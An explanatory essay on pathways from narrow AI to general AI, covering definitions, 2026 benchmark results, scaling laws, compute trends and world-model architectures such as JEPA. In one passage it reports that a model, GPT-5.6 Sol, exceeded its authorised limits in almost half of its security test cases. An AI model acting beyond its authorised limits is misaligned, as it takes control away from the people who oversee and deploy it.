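# Routes from narrow AI to artificial general intelligence, and what could follow if they are badly governed

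## What separates narrow AI from general AI, and where systems stand

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how many kinds of task they can do. A narrow AI does one kind, such as playing chess or reading medical scans, and may do it better than any person. General-purpose AI does many kinds. For example, the large language models behind today's chatbots translate, write code and answer questions about law or biology. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would handle new and complex problems across most fields about as well as people do. Superintelligence would far exceed both individuals and large organisations in nearly all fields.

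Many of the largest AI organisations now treat AGI as a concrete target, to be reached within about a decade, according to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026). This gives two questions practical importance: how could today's systems become general, and what could follow if governments and companies govern the change badly or not at all? The Millennium Project, a network of futures researchers, put both questions to AI experts in *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023).

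### Where the definitions part

The Millennium Project defines AGI as a general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code, act autonomously and tackle novel problems with strategies at least as good as a person's. It classes all AI that existed in 2023 as narrow, which puts ChatGPT in the same category as a chess program. Jerome Glenn's paper for the same organisation, *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, is more careful and leaves a grey area between narrow and general AI for general-purpose systems.

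The Millennium Project's definition is unusual in requiring a system to edit its own code. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) collects the definitions that companies use, which concern only results. OpenAI's charter describes systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and Google describes AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. A system could meet both definitions without editing its own code. The Millennium Project's wording makes self-improvement part of what AGI is, whereas many people regard it as one possible way of reaching AGI.

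The term "superintelligence" has a similar problem. The Millennium Project reserves it for an AGI that has become independent of humans and pursues its own purposes without their understanding or control. By that definition, a superintelligence under human control is a contradiction. Genewein and colleagues define the term by capability alone. Their superintelligence would reliably beat groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and would need perhaps a tenth of the time. This definition is more useful because it leaves open whether humans could control such a system, which can then be judged on evidence.

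Some researchers no longer define AGI by a single threshold. Morris and colleagues proposed "levels of AGI" in 2023. As Fletcher and Khan summarise it, the scheme grades a system's performance and generality separately and treats AGI as a path. One level, "Competent AGI", means matching the median person's ability on most cognitive tasks, and Genewein and colleagues use it as their definition of AGI. Fletcher and Khan object that the scheme does not specify which tasks should count or how to sample them. This is a serious gap, because the same model can be rated higher or lower depending on the tasks chosen.

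The Legg-Hutter score, which Genewein and colleagues use as formal grounding, answers that objection by averaging an agent's performance across all computable tasks, with more weight on tasks that a short program can generate. Nobody can calculate the score for a real system, but it is conceptually useful because it treats intelligence as a continuum with no natural threshold for "general".

### Why the line is a range

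AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, is a narrow AI. It learned Go from the rules alone by playing against a copy of itself, and its superhuman skill at the game is of no use elsewhere. Gato, also from DeepMind, is harder to classify. Glenn describes a single network, with one set of internal settings, that can perform 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images, chatting and stacking blocks with a robot arm. He rightly does not count it as AGI, because being able to do many tasks does not by itself make a system general.

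GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has no such list. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports demonstrations in which the model laid out circuit boards, wrote code for 3D designs and deployed web applications from a written request. A law-software company praised its legal drafting. The model also does well in puzzle games without instructions. This is a different achievement from breadth, because the player has to work out what the task is.

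AI systems differ in at least three ways: how well they perform, how many fields they cover, and how they handle unfamiliar problems. AlphaZero performs extremely well but in very few fields, and the same is true of a calculator. Outperforming people at a task therefore does not by itself make a machine general.

### How today's systems work

Current general-purpose systems are neural networks, which turn an input into an output using a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the usual training process, as Genewein and colleagues describe it, developers first have the network make predictions about a huge body of human-made data, mostly text, and adjust the parameters to reduce the errors. After several rounds of tuning, they freeze the parameters and release the model. It can use whatever a user gives it, but its parameters stay fixed as it works.

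Much of the later tuning is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error and actions that earn a reward become more likely. Genewein and colleagues note that these later stages, often built on artificial practice tasks, have started to use as much compute (the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a system) as the first stage, or more. Effective compute also accounts for better algorithms, so a method that needs a third of the calculation for the same result counts as tripling the hardware. They estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, based on yearly factors of 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten, and they warn that each factor is uncertain.

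An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter and reacting to what happens. Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues what its developers or users intend. An agent can have the skill to do a task and still be poorly aligned, as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, was in security evaluations. Live Science reports that it went beyond its authorised limits in almost half of the test cases.

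### The 2023 study and its five routes

The Millennium Project's steering committee wrote 22 questions and picked 55 "AGI experts and thought leaders" from the United States, China, Britain, Canada, the European Union and Russia. The experts could choose which questions to answer. Some gave interviews and others wrote replies; for the rest, The Millennium Project collected statements they had already published online. *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* describes the second phase, in which 335 futurists, diplomats and AGI experts from 65 countries assessed 40 possible regulations and guidelines and five models of global governance. The third phase produced five scenarios that run to 2035.

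The first phase is good evidence of which ideas were in circulation but poor evidence of how many experts held them, because its organisers chose the participants rather than sampling at random. Several contributors ran companies that were building the technology, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Remarks taken from public talks were not made in response to the question printed above them. The question's wording also invites alarming replies, because experts had to name "the most important serious outcomes" of bad governance or none, which left no obvious way to answer for someone who expected little harm. The answers are old by the standards of this field.

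The study's answers and Glenn's paper together describe five routes to AGI. The first is to make today's models larger and train them on more data. The second is to find an essential component that is thought to be missing, such as a coherent internal model of how the world works. The third is to have a system learn from sensors, connected devices and the internet. The fourth is for AI to improve itself, with each version helping to build a better successor. The fifth is to have many systems work together, with general ability expected to arise from their interaction. The routes overlap, and some people describe more than one. In a single answer, Ben Goertzel, who heads the AI network SingularityNET, described combining existing components, linking networks of AIs, and a system that rewrites itself.

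*From AGI to ASI*, written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, sets out four pathways that resemble this list: scaling, shifts in the basic method, collectives of agents, and recursive improvement. Genewein and colleagues assume that AGI exists and ask how it could become artificial superintelligence (ASI), but their analysis also bears on the earlier step to AGI. They expect the same trends, such as larger training runs and AI that speeds up AI research, to push systems towards AGI as well as beyond it. They also report a fairly broad consensus that the present approach will not reach human-level AGI without additions such as continual learning.

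Not all of this applies to today's systems. A collective of a million human-level agents is a plausible superintelligence, but a million of today's agents may only repeat one another's mistakes. Genewein and colleagues also don't treat the sensor-and-internet route as a separate pathway. They expect systems to train on data from their own interactions, but they leave forecasts about robotics outside their scope.

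### Where systems stand at the end of 2026

The most striking recent evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, the third in a series of tests. It consists of abstract, turn-based puzzle games that use no language and need no outside knowledge. Players get no instructions and must explore, infer the goal, work out the rules and plan a way through. François Chollet (2026) reported that humans could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported similarly low scores for two leading models of that spring, 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

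GPT-6 Astra followed in September. It scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the test's organiser. A harness is the software that connects a model to the test and manages its memory. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness lets a model use memory features designed by its developer, which for Astra means preserving its hidden reasoning between requests and compressing long histories.

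OpenAI had already argued that memory was holding its models' scores down. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) described a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with retained reasoning and compression switched on.

ARC Prize's detailed results for Astra also suggest that much of what looked like an inability to work out new rules was an inability to retain them. On the Standard harness, Astra's score ranges from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning effort the tester allows. On the Provider Adapter harness, it never drops below 96.7%, even with reasoning effort set to "none". Which score to emphasize depends on the purpose. The Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be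 able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter score is closer to what a customer with the full product would get.

Astra also learned quickly. On the Provider Adapter harness, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, though that baseline is the median among people who completed the level and so leaves out those who gave up. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating humans from machines, but it still declines to call Astra an AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and its games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike most of life.

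Others were less reserved. At the launch OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people looking back might date the creation of AGI to about this time and that "it might be about this model", according to Live Science. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. A contributor to Entrepreneur replied in *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* that OpenAI itself had never claimed this. That is hard to reconcile with Brockman's remark, though he was making a tentative guess about how people will later see the matter. The same article cites Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school, who prefers the term "jagged AGI", meaning AI that is superhuman in some areas and unreliable in others.

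Financial interests complicate the argument. Huang sells the chips these models run on. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as the point at which OpenAI's technology had generated $100 billion in profit, and Fletcher and Khan point out that a contractual threshold like this can reward a company for delaying announcing AGI or keeping the term vague.

Outside researchers also question how OpenAI reports its results. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford University accuse AI companies of rerunning tests under slightly different conditions to get the highest score. Live Science treats it as a sign of trouble that a draft sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, while the public page later showed 99.9%. ARC Prize's results list both figures, 98.6% at the "max" effort setting and 99.9% at "high", which suggests that the two scores came from different settings. Choosing the higher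 score is a mild case of the practice Reuel and Hardy criticize, and it makes no substantive difference.

Whether Astra is an AGI depends heavily on the definition.

| Definition | What a system must do | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Not shown. It scored 41.4% on a test of multistep business tasks. |
| ARC Prize | Acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human | Shown for closed puzzle games only. |
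| "Competent AGI" | Match the median person on most cognitive tasks | Arguable. The answer turns on which tasks count. |
| The Millennium Project | Learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on novel problems | Partly. It acts and writes its own tools, but these tests do not show it rewriting itself. |
| Legg-Hutter score | Nothing in particular; the scale has no threshold | A place on a continuum, with no verdict. |

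Astra's case for counting as AGI is strongest under the "Competent AGI" definition, because the median person is a modest standard for a system that writes proofs and software. The case is much weaker under the charter's definition.

General rankings are no steadier. The research firm Artificial Analysis combines many tests into one Intelligence Index. On the scores that Live Science cites, Astra did no better than its predecessor and trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. But on version 5 of the index, Astra was eight points ahead of Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 59, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). By mid-November, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Reliability lags behind. Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on a separate Artificial Analysis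 scale for factual recall and invented answers with a score of 54, on a range from −100 to +100.

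## The view that larger versions of today's systems will become general

Scaling means improving a system by giving it more compute, data and parameters. People who hold the scaling view think scaling will take today's systems most or all of the way to AGI. They include larger pretraining, which is the first stage of training, as well as more reinforcement learning afterwards and more computation while a model works on an answer.

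Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for this view in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published in November 2026. He says that developers mostly train one very large predictor on a huge body of data rather than building abilities one at a time, and that later techniques such as prompting and reinforcement learning bring out abilities the predictor already has. If he is right, progress depends mainly on improving the predictor.

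### Why predicting text might produce general ability

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text that people wrote. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, argued in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that learning by imitating people need not limit a system to matching them. To predict the next token well, he said, a system has to understand the reality that produced it. People's thoughts, feelings and ideas shape what they write, so a predictor that models these causes will do better than one that only tracks which words tend to follow which.

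*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of an online transcript in which a physics student asks a professor a question, and the professor thinks and then answers. A system that has to predict the answer before seeing it needs some of the professor's knowledge of physics.

Sutskever also argued that a good enough model, if asked what a person of great insight and ability would do, could work out the answer from what it knows about ordinary people, even if no such person exists.

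The first step is persuasive as a claim about a perfect predictor. Real models fall well short of that, and they can remove much of their error by learning grammar, style and common facts. The argument does not establish how small the error must become before a model can reduce it further only by learning the physics. The second step is weaker, and Sutskever claimed only that it should work "to a pretty decent degree". Although he was a leading advocate of next-token prediction, he did not expect it to be enough on its own. He told Patel in 2023 that "this exact paradigm" was probably not quite the form AGI would take, and the Millennium Project summarises his view as a continuation of deep learning plus "something small", such as self-play between agents.

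There is also a theoretical argument based on AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that combines prediction with planning and has the highest possible Legg-Hutter score. Genewein and colleagues explain that prediction could in principle account for most of what AIXI does. Pretraining on internet text then looks like a limited approximation of AIXI's predictor, and developers would still have to add the planning. They say the argument is neither complete nor conclusive.

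Reinforcement learning can take a model beyond imitation because it requires no human solutions to copy. In the simple form that Sutskever described to Patel in November 2025, a model gets a problem, takes perhaps hundreds of thousands of actions or steps of thought, and produces a solution. A grader scores the solution, and that score becomes the training signal for every step that led to it. The method suits mathematics and programming, where solutions can be graded reliably. The model can then use more computation when it answers a user, by writing out intermediate steps and trying several approaches.

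Supporters of scaling often cite the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson". In Genewein and colleagues' version, learning and planning are both forms of search, so more compute means more search and more intelligence. They add that brute-force search fails on almost everything except toy problems, and that the large gains came from searching more efficiently. This qualification is important because somebody has to invent a better search method, and more hardware does not automatically supply one.

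### What a tenfold increase in compute buys

Researchers measure prediction error as "loss", which is high when a model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. The relation between loss and compute is approximately a power law, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives as:

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

C is the compute used in training, and L(C) is the resulting loss. L∞ is the loss that would remain however much compute a developer used, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The constant A sets how much loss there is to begin with that more compute can remove, and the exponent α determines how quickly it shrinks as compute increases.

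For example, *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports a fit with α = 0.065 and a loss floor of about 0.99. A model with a loss of 2.49 would be 1.50 above that floor. Ten times the compute would multiply this gap by 10^(−0.065), or 0.86, reducing the gap to 1.29 and total loss to 2.28. Another tenfold increase would reduce total loss to 2.10. The first increase lowers loss by 0.21, and the second lowers it by 0.18 while using ten times as much compute. Halving the original gap would take about 43,000 times the original compute.

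The exponent is uncertain. Fitting the same data without a floor gives 0.044, and *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that leaving out the floor can make the exponent look less than half its true size. The momentum study also found that no single exponent fit its whole range. The value was about 0.115 for small training runs and 0.032 for large ones. At 0.032, a tenfold increase gives only about half the improvement in the example. The formula summarises the runs researchers have tried and may not hold far beyond them.

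### Why lower loss does not tell us which abilities will appear

Loss is an average over every token in a test text. Most tokens depend on common patterns, while the ability to find a flaw in a proof affects very few. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) describes one explanation of the power law based on this difference. If a few skills are very common in the data and many are rare, and a model learns the common ones first, its average loss will fall along a smooth curve. The model can still acquire individual skills at any point along that curve, and the curve does not show which skill will come next.

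A smooth curve is also weak evidence of understanding. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* found that models trained to predict random walks (sequences of random steps through a network) follow power laws about as closely as models trained on language. A model trained on these walks has only the network's links to learn.

OpenAI has had the same problem predicting abilities from loss, which it calls log-perplexity. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully in written steps. Pachocki links values below 0.8 to major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and says it was not clear beforehand that they would appear at those levels. He expects more at 0.68 to 0.7 but does not know what they will be, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Nobody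 has identified a loss at which a system becomes general.

Some researchers doubt that abilities appear suddenly at all. Genewein and colleagues cite analyses in which at least some apparent jumps come from the way researchers score the test. A gradual improvement in skill can produce a sharp rise in score if, for example, a ten-step problem earns credit only when every step is right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time, with independent errors, solves about 11% of such problems. At 95% per step, it solves about 60%.

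This objection does little to weaken the scaling view. The jump still matters to users, since a single false step makes a proof invalid. Gradual improvement is easier to forecast than sudden jumps, but forecasters have to be measuring the right skill beforehand, and OpenAI's account suggests that developers often are not.

### Three more years of growth in effective compute

Genewein and colleagues use yearly factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithms. The hardware factor is based on six decades of records, and the other two on about one decade. One measure of progress in algorithms is the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012.

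The factors multiply because more money buys more chips, each dollar's worth of chips does more calculation, and each calculation achieves more. Growth of 11.25 times a year comes to a factor of about 1,400 over three years. Rounding the yearly figure to ten gives the factor of 1,000 that Genewein and colleagues think possible by the end of the decade. Changing one assumption changes the result a great deal.

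| Assumption | Growth per year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware 1.5, spending 2.5, algorithms 3 | 11.25 times | about 1,400 times |
| The same, rounded down | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| Algorithms improve 6 times a year instead | 22.5 times | about 11,400 times |
| Spending stops growing | 4.5 times | about 90 times |
| Total computing capacity grows 2.5 times, algorithms 3 | 7.5 times | about 420 times |

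The sixfold figure for algorithms is a higher estimate that the same report cites. The last row uses data from the research group Epoch AI. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Capacity is an amount of calculation, so this figure should already include the effect of better chips. The comparable figure in the first row is 1.5 × 2.5, or 3.75, which suggests that the standard estimate is somewhat high for the past two years.

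In the worked example, a thousandfold increase in compute would cut the removable loss from 1.50 to 0.96 and total loss from 2.49 to 1.95. This is a large improvement by the standards of the field, but a much smaller one than the increase in compute might suggest.

### The record since 2023

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, so researchers can compare models that took different tests. The first four scores below come from two Epoch pages, *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra*, and the last comes from Bogaart and colleagues.

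| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 |
| December 2024 | o1, an early reasoning model | 142.3 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 167 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 |

Epoch found that the best score rose by roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Small differences between editions mean little, partly because Epoch changed its statistical method in 2026, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. The rise of almost 50 points is far too large for the change in method to explain.

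The leading companies have also stayed close together. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 166 in October, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. One would expect this if success came from a common recipe and large computers, though the companies also copy one another's ideas.

Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose even more steeply. The best system solved about 5% of the original 50 problems in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch then found errors in 42% of problems across all of FrontierMath and issued a corrected Tier 4 with 43 problems in June 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the new set in September and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, after which Epoch declared the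 tier saturated. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, and faulty answers may have held down the early scores, but errors on that scale could explain only part of a rise of more than 90 points.

### Which kind of scaling produced the gains

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, analysed the pretraining loss figures that OpenAI published for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, but since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one.

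OpenAI's models still improved enormously during the slow period, with GPT-5 scoring 24 points more than GPT-4 on Epoch's index. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and longer reasoning. For pretraining, the figures also support an earlier news report by Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati, *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of ‘GPT’ AI Improvements Slows*, that improvement was slowing.

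This counts against the simple version of the view, in which bigger pretraining runs produce most of the progress. The broader version survives, but partly by adding a new idea, which is to use reinforcement learning to teach a language model to reason at length. Researchers had to discover that this worked before anyone could scale it up. Sutskever remarked to Patel that the reasoning in o1 arguably did not use an especially large amount of compute.

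Pretraining became prominent again in 2026. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes OpenAI's data as confirmation that the method can still improve. The recent part of the curve supports him, but it does not show that model size caused the improvement. OpenAI credits long-term investment in both research and compute. If compute had grown at a constant rate and nothing else had changed, the power law would give a smooth curve that gradually flattened. A sudden steepening suggests a jump in compute, a better method or a measurement error.

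The figures may be flawed. The test data come from OpenAI's own codebase, and the company admits that the sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the figures correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some progress in the slow period, but it came too early to explain the drop in 2026.

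Loss also does not measure gains from the other kind of scaling, because reasoning in written steps makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that Pachocki's post acknowledges this limitation.

### Diminishing returns, chips and power

Supporters of scaling cannot deny diminishing returns, which are part of the power law, but they reply that a small drop in loss can matter a great deal, as the mathematics results suggest. Genewein and colleagues describe two possibilities. If ability grows in proportion to effective compute, progress will be exponential. If each equal step in ability requires multiplying compute again, progress will be steady at best. Epoch's index looks more like the second case, since it has risen roughly 15 points a year while effective compute has grown roughly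 tenfold a year. Nobody knows how much a point matters in practice, but steady progress on this scale appears to depend on compute continuing to multiply.

That makes money, chips and electricity serious constraints. If spending grows 2.5 times a year, it rises almost sixteenfold in three years, and after five years a $1 billion project would become a $98 billion one. Only very large revenues could pay for that. Chips also spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and this gets worse as models grow.

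The usual reply is that greater efficiency can replace some of the hardware, and better algorithms do not require new power stations. "Mixture-of-experts" models, for example, save computation by using only part of the network for each token. This is a good reason to expect progress to slow rather than stop. Even with flat spending, the estimates above give a ninetyfold increase in three years. But researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so progress in algorithms depends partly on hardware. AI that speeds up research could also change these estimates.

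The supply of chips has kept growing quickly so far. Bogaart and colleagues report that the chip company Broadcom doubled its shipments of TPUs, Google's AI chips, in a single quarter, measured by computing power.

### When the text runs out

A shortage of human writing is harder to solve with money. Extra compute improves a model most when parameters and data grow together. DeepMind showed this with Chinchilla, which outperformed larger models trained on too little data. But people produce new text far more slowly than companies enlarge their models, and Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. Sutskever told Patel in 2023 that the data would run out one day.

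One way to get more training data is to use synthetic data, which models generate themselves. Simply training each model on the previous one's output can make results level off or get worse. A more promising method uses extra compute to search for better answers and discard bad ones, then trains the next model on what remains. AlphaZero improved at Go in much this way. Developers can also build simulations and practice tasks, so that more compute produces more experience to learn from.

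This is convincing where a program can check the result. A proof checker rejects false proofs, and tests expose much broken code. There is no comparable check for business strategy or diplomatic advice, and mistakes in these areas can pass into the next model's training. GPT-6 Astra scored nearly full marks on FrontierMath Tier 4 but 41.4% on multistep business tasks, which fits this pattern, though the two tests may differ in difficulty for other reasons.

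By November 2025 Sutskever had moved further from the scaling view. He told Patel that a hundred times more scale would make a difference but would not transform everything, because models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He gave the example of a teenager, who learns to drive in about ten hours without anyone designing graded exercises. The Decoder (2025) reported that he later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but "something important" would still be missing. He now runs Safe Superintelligence, which has much less money than its largest rivals, so he has a commercial reason to think that ideas matter more than hardware, while OpenAI has a commercial reason to think the opposite.

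His objection concerns what "general" means. If every field needs its own set of graded tasks, scaling will produce a growing list of skills, and systems may still struggle in fields nobody prepared them for. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are some evidence against this, because it learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than people usually needed. But although players have to work out the goal themselves, each game has fixed rules and a definite point at which a level is complete. In that respect the games resemble the tasks that reinforcement learning already handles well.

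## The view that an essential component is still missing

Other researchers agree with Sutskever that scaling will leave something important missing, and they have proposed different answers for what it is. Yann LeCun, who left Meta in 2025 to found AMI Labs, wants systems to learn a world model, an internal representation of how their surroundings work that lets them predict the results of actions. Stuart Russell of Berkeley emphasises planning at several levels of detail, and Judea Pearl of UCLA emphasises reasoning about causes. François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, cares most about how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Gary Marcus, Pedro Domingos and Ben Goertzel want to join neural networks to symbolic reasoning, which uses explicit facts and rules.

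### Planning and causes

Russell told The Millennium Project in 2023 that nobody knew how to get AI to plan at several levels, as people do. Someone going to the airport decides to take a taxi long before deciding where to put each foot. Russell's example of planning at a single level is AlphaGo, DeepMind's first Go program, which could look 50 or 60 moves ahead. A robot might have to send its motors a command every millisecond, so looking ahead the same number of steps would cover only about 50 milliseconds. He thought the necessary ideas would take at least a decade to emerge, and perhaps another decade to work at the scale of AGI.

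Russell also said that people inherit many of these levels from their culture. That helps language models, because human writing is full of plans already divided into steps. A model can write "book a flight" and fill in the details later. Text helps much less with moving a hand, so his objection is stronger for robots than for office work.

Pearl thinks the missing component is a causal model that can answer counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened if one thing had been different. Suppose half of the patients who take a drug survive, and so do half of those who don't. The drug may do nothing, or it may save everyone who would otherwise have died and kill everyone who would otherwise have lived. A perfect randomised trial would produce the same figures in both cases. But without the drug, a patient who took it and died would still have died in the first case and would have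 lived in the second. Only knowledge of how the drug works can show which case is true, however much data of this kind a system has.

Pearl's objection is sound as a point about data, but it does not show that language models lack causal knowledge. They train on textbooks in which people explain how drugs work, and they can use those explanations without discovering them. The objection matters most in new science, where nobody has yet written the explanation down.

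### How LeCun's architecture works

LeCun's objection begins with what today's models predict. A language model can give a probability to every word in its vocabulary, but nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. Dawid and LeCun explain in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) that a model forced to make a single prediction for an image tends to produce a blurry average of the possibilities.

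His alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which predicts an abstract representation of what comes next. In a video of a ball rolling past a tree, the movement of each leaf is unpredictable and has no effect on the ball. A JEPA can omit the leaves from its representation and keep the ball's position and speed.

A JEPA that plans actions has two main parts. An encoder turns an observation, such as a video frame, into a long list of numbers called a representation. A predictor takes that representation and a possible action, and estimates the representation of the next observation. During training, the encoder also processes the observation that really came next, and the training program adjusts both parts to reduce the difference. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) gives the quantity to minimise, which in slightly simplified form is:

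‖P(E(o), a) − E(o′)‖² + λR(E)

Here o is the current observation, a is the action and o′ is the next observation. E is the encoder and P is the predictor, so the first term is the prediction error. The second term prevents collapse, in which the encoder produces the same numbers for every observation, making the predictions perfectly accurate but useless. R penalises collapse, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

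Leaving out details such as the leaves does not remove all uncertainty. A car approaching a junction, for example, may turn left or right. LeCun's full design handles this with an extra variable that represents the unknown choice, so the predictor can make a separate prediction for each possibility instead of averaging them.

The trained system can then plan. It encodes a picture of the goal, uses the predictor to estimate the results of many sequences of actions, and chooses the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the goal. It carries out the first action, takes a new observation and plans again.

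A single JEPA suits short-term prediction. LeCun proposes stacking several, with the lower ones predicting the next moments in detail and the higher ones predicting further ahead in less detail. The higher levels could break a long task into smaller goals for the lower levels, an ability Russell says is missing. Other modules would perceive the world, remember recent events, propose actions and estimate how bad each outcome would be. A "configurator" would set up the other modules for each task, according to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*.

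### What JEPA systems have done so far

The most substantial test came from LeCun's former group at Meta. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder with up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip and trained the model to predict representations of the hidden parts. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm and records of its movements.

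The system controlled robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. Without training on these tasks, it could move an arm to within 4 centimetres of a position shown in a picture, and pick up objects and place them elsewhere. This is impressive given how little robot data it was trained on.

For the pick-and-place task, however, the researchers gave the system two intermediate pictures as well as the final goal. The first showed the arm grasping the object and the second showed the object near its destination. The system worked towards the first picture for four steps, the second for ten and the final goal for four. People had therefore done the high-level planning that LeCun expects the stacked version to do.

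Speed is another limit. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2 takes about 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with about four minutes for a system that generates pixels. The difference supports LeCun's case for abstract prediction, but 16 seconds is still far too long for tasks such as catching a falling cup.

Later work has reduced the computing power the method needs. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a JEPA with only 15 million parameters that trains on one graphics chip in a few hours. It plans up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pretrained models and is competitive on a range of simple control tasks. But LeCun is a co-author, and the paper calls existing JEPA methods "fragile" because they need complicated measures to avoid collapse. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) describes earlier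 planning results as promising but still limited. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) cites new research on hierarchical planning, so the stacked version is at least under study.

V-JEPA 2 also makes LeCun's route harder to separate from scaling. Its accuracy on video tests rose by 1.0 point when the researchers trained it on 22 million videos instead of 2 million, and by another 1.5 points when they enlarged the model from 300 million to a billion parameters. They also connected it to a language model, which could then answer questions about videos. If LeCun is right about the missing component, companies could add it to their existing systems and scale up the combination.

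### Joining neural networks to symbolic reasoning

Marcus has argued for decades that general intelligence needs both neural networks and symbolic systems. Neural networks are good at recognising patterns in messy data, but their knowledge is spread across millions or billions of parameters, which makes it hard to check or correct a single fact. Symbolic systems store facts and rules explicitly and can apply the rules to new cases, but someone or something has to supply those rules.

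Goertzel's OpenCog Hyperon is the most ambitious hybrid design. It has neural networks for recognising patterns, a logic engine for abstract reasoning and an evolutionary program that creates new procedures by varying old ones and keeping the best. All three read from and write to a shared knowledge graph (a network of linked facts), and a goal system directs their work.

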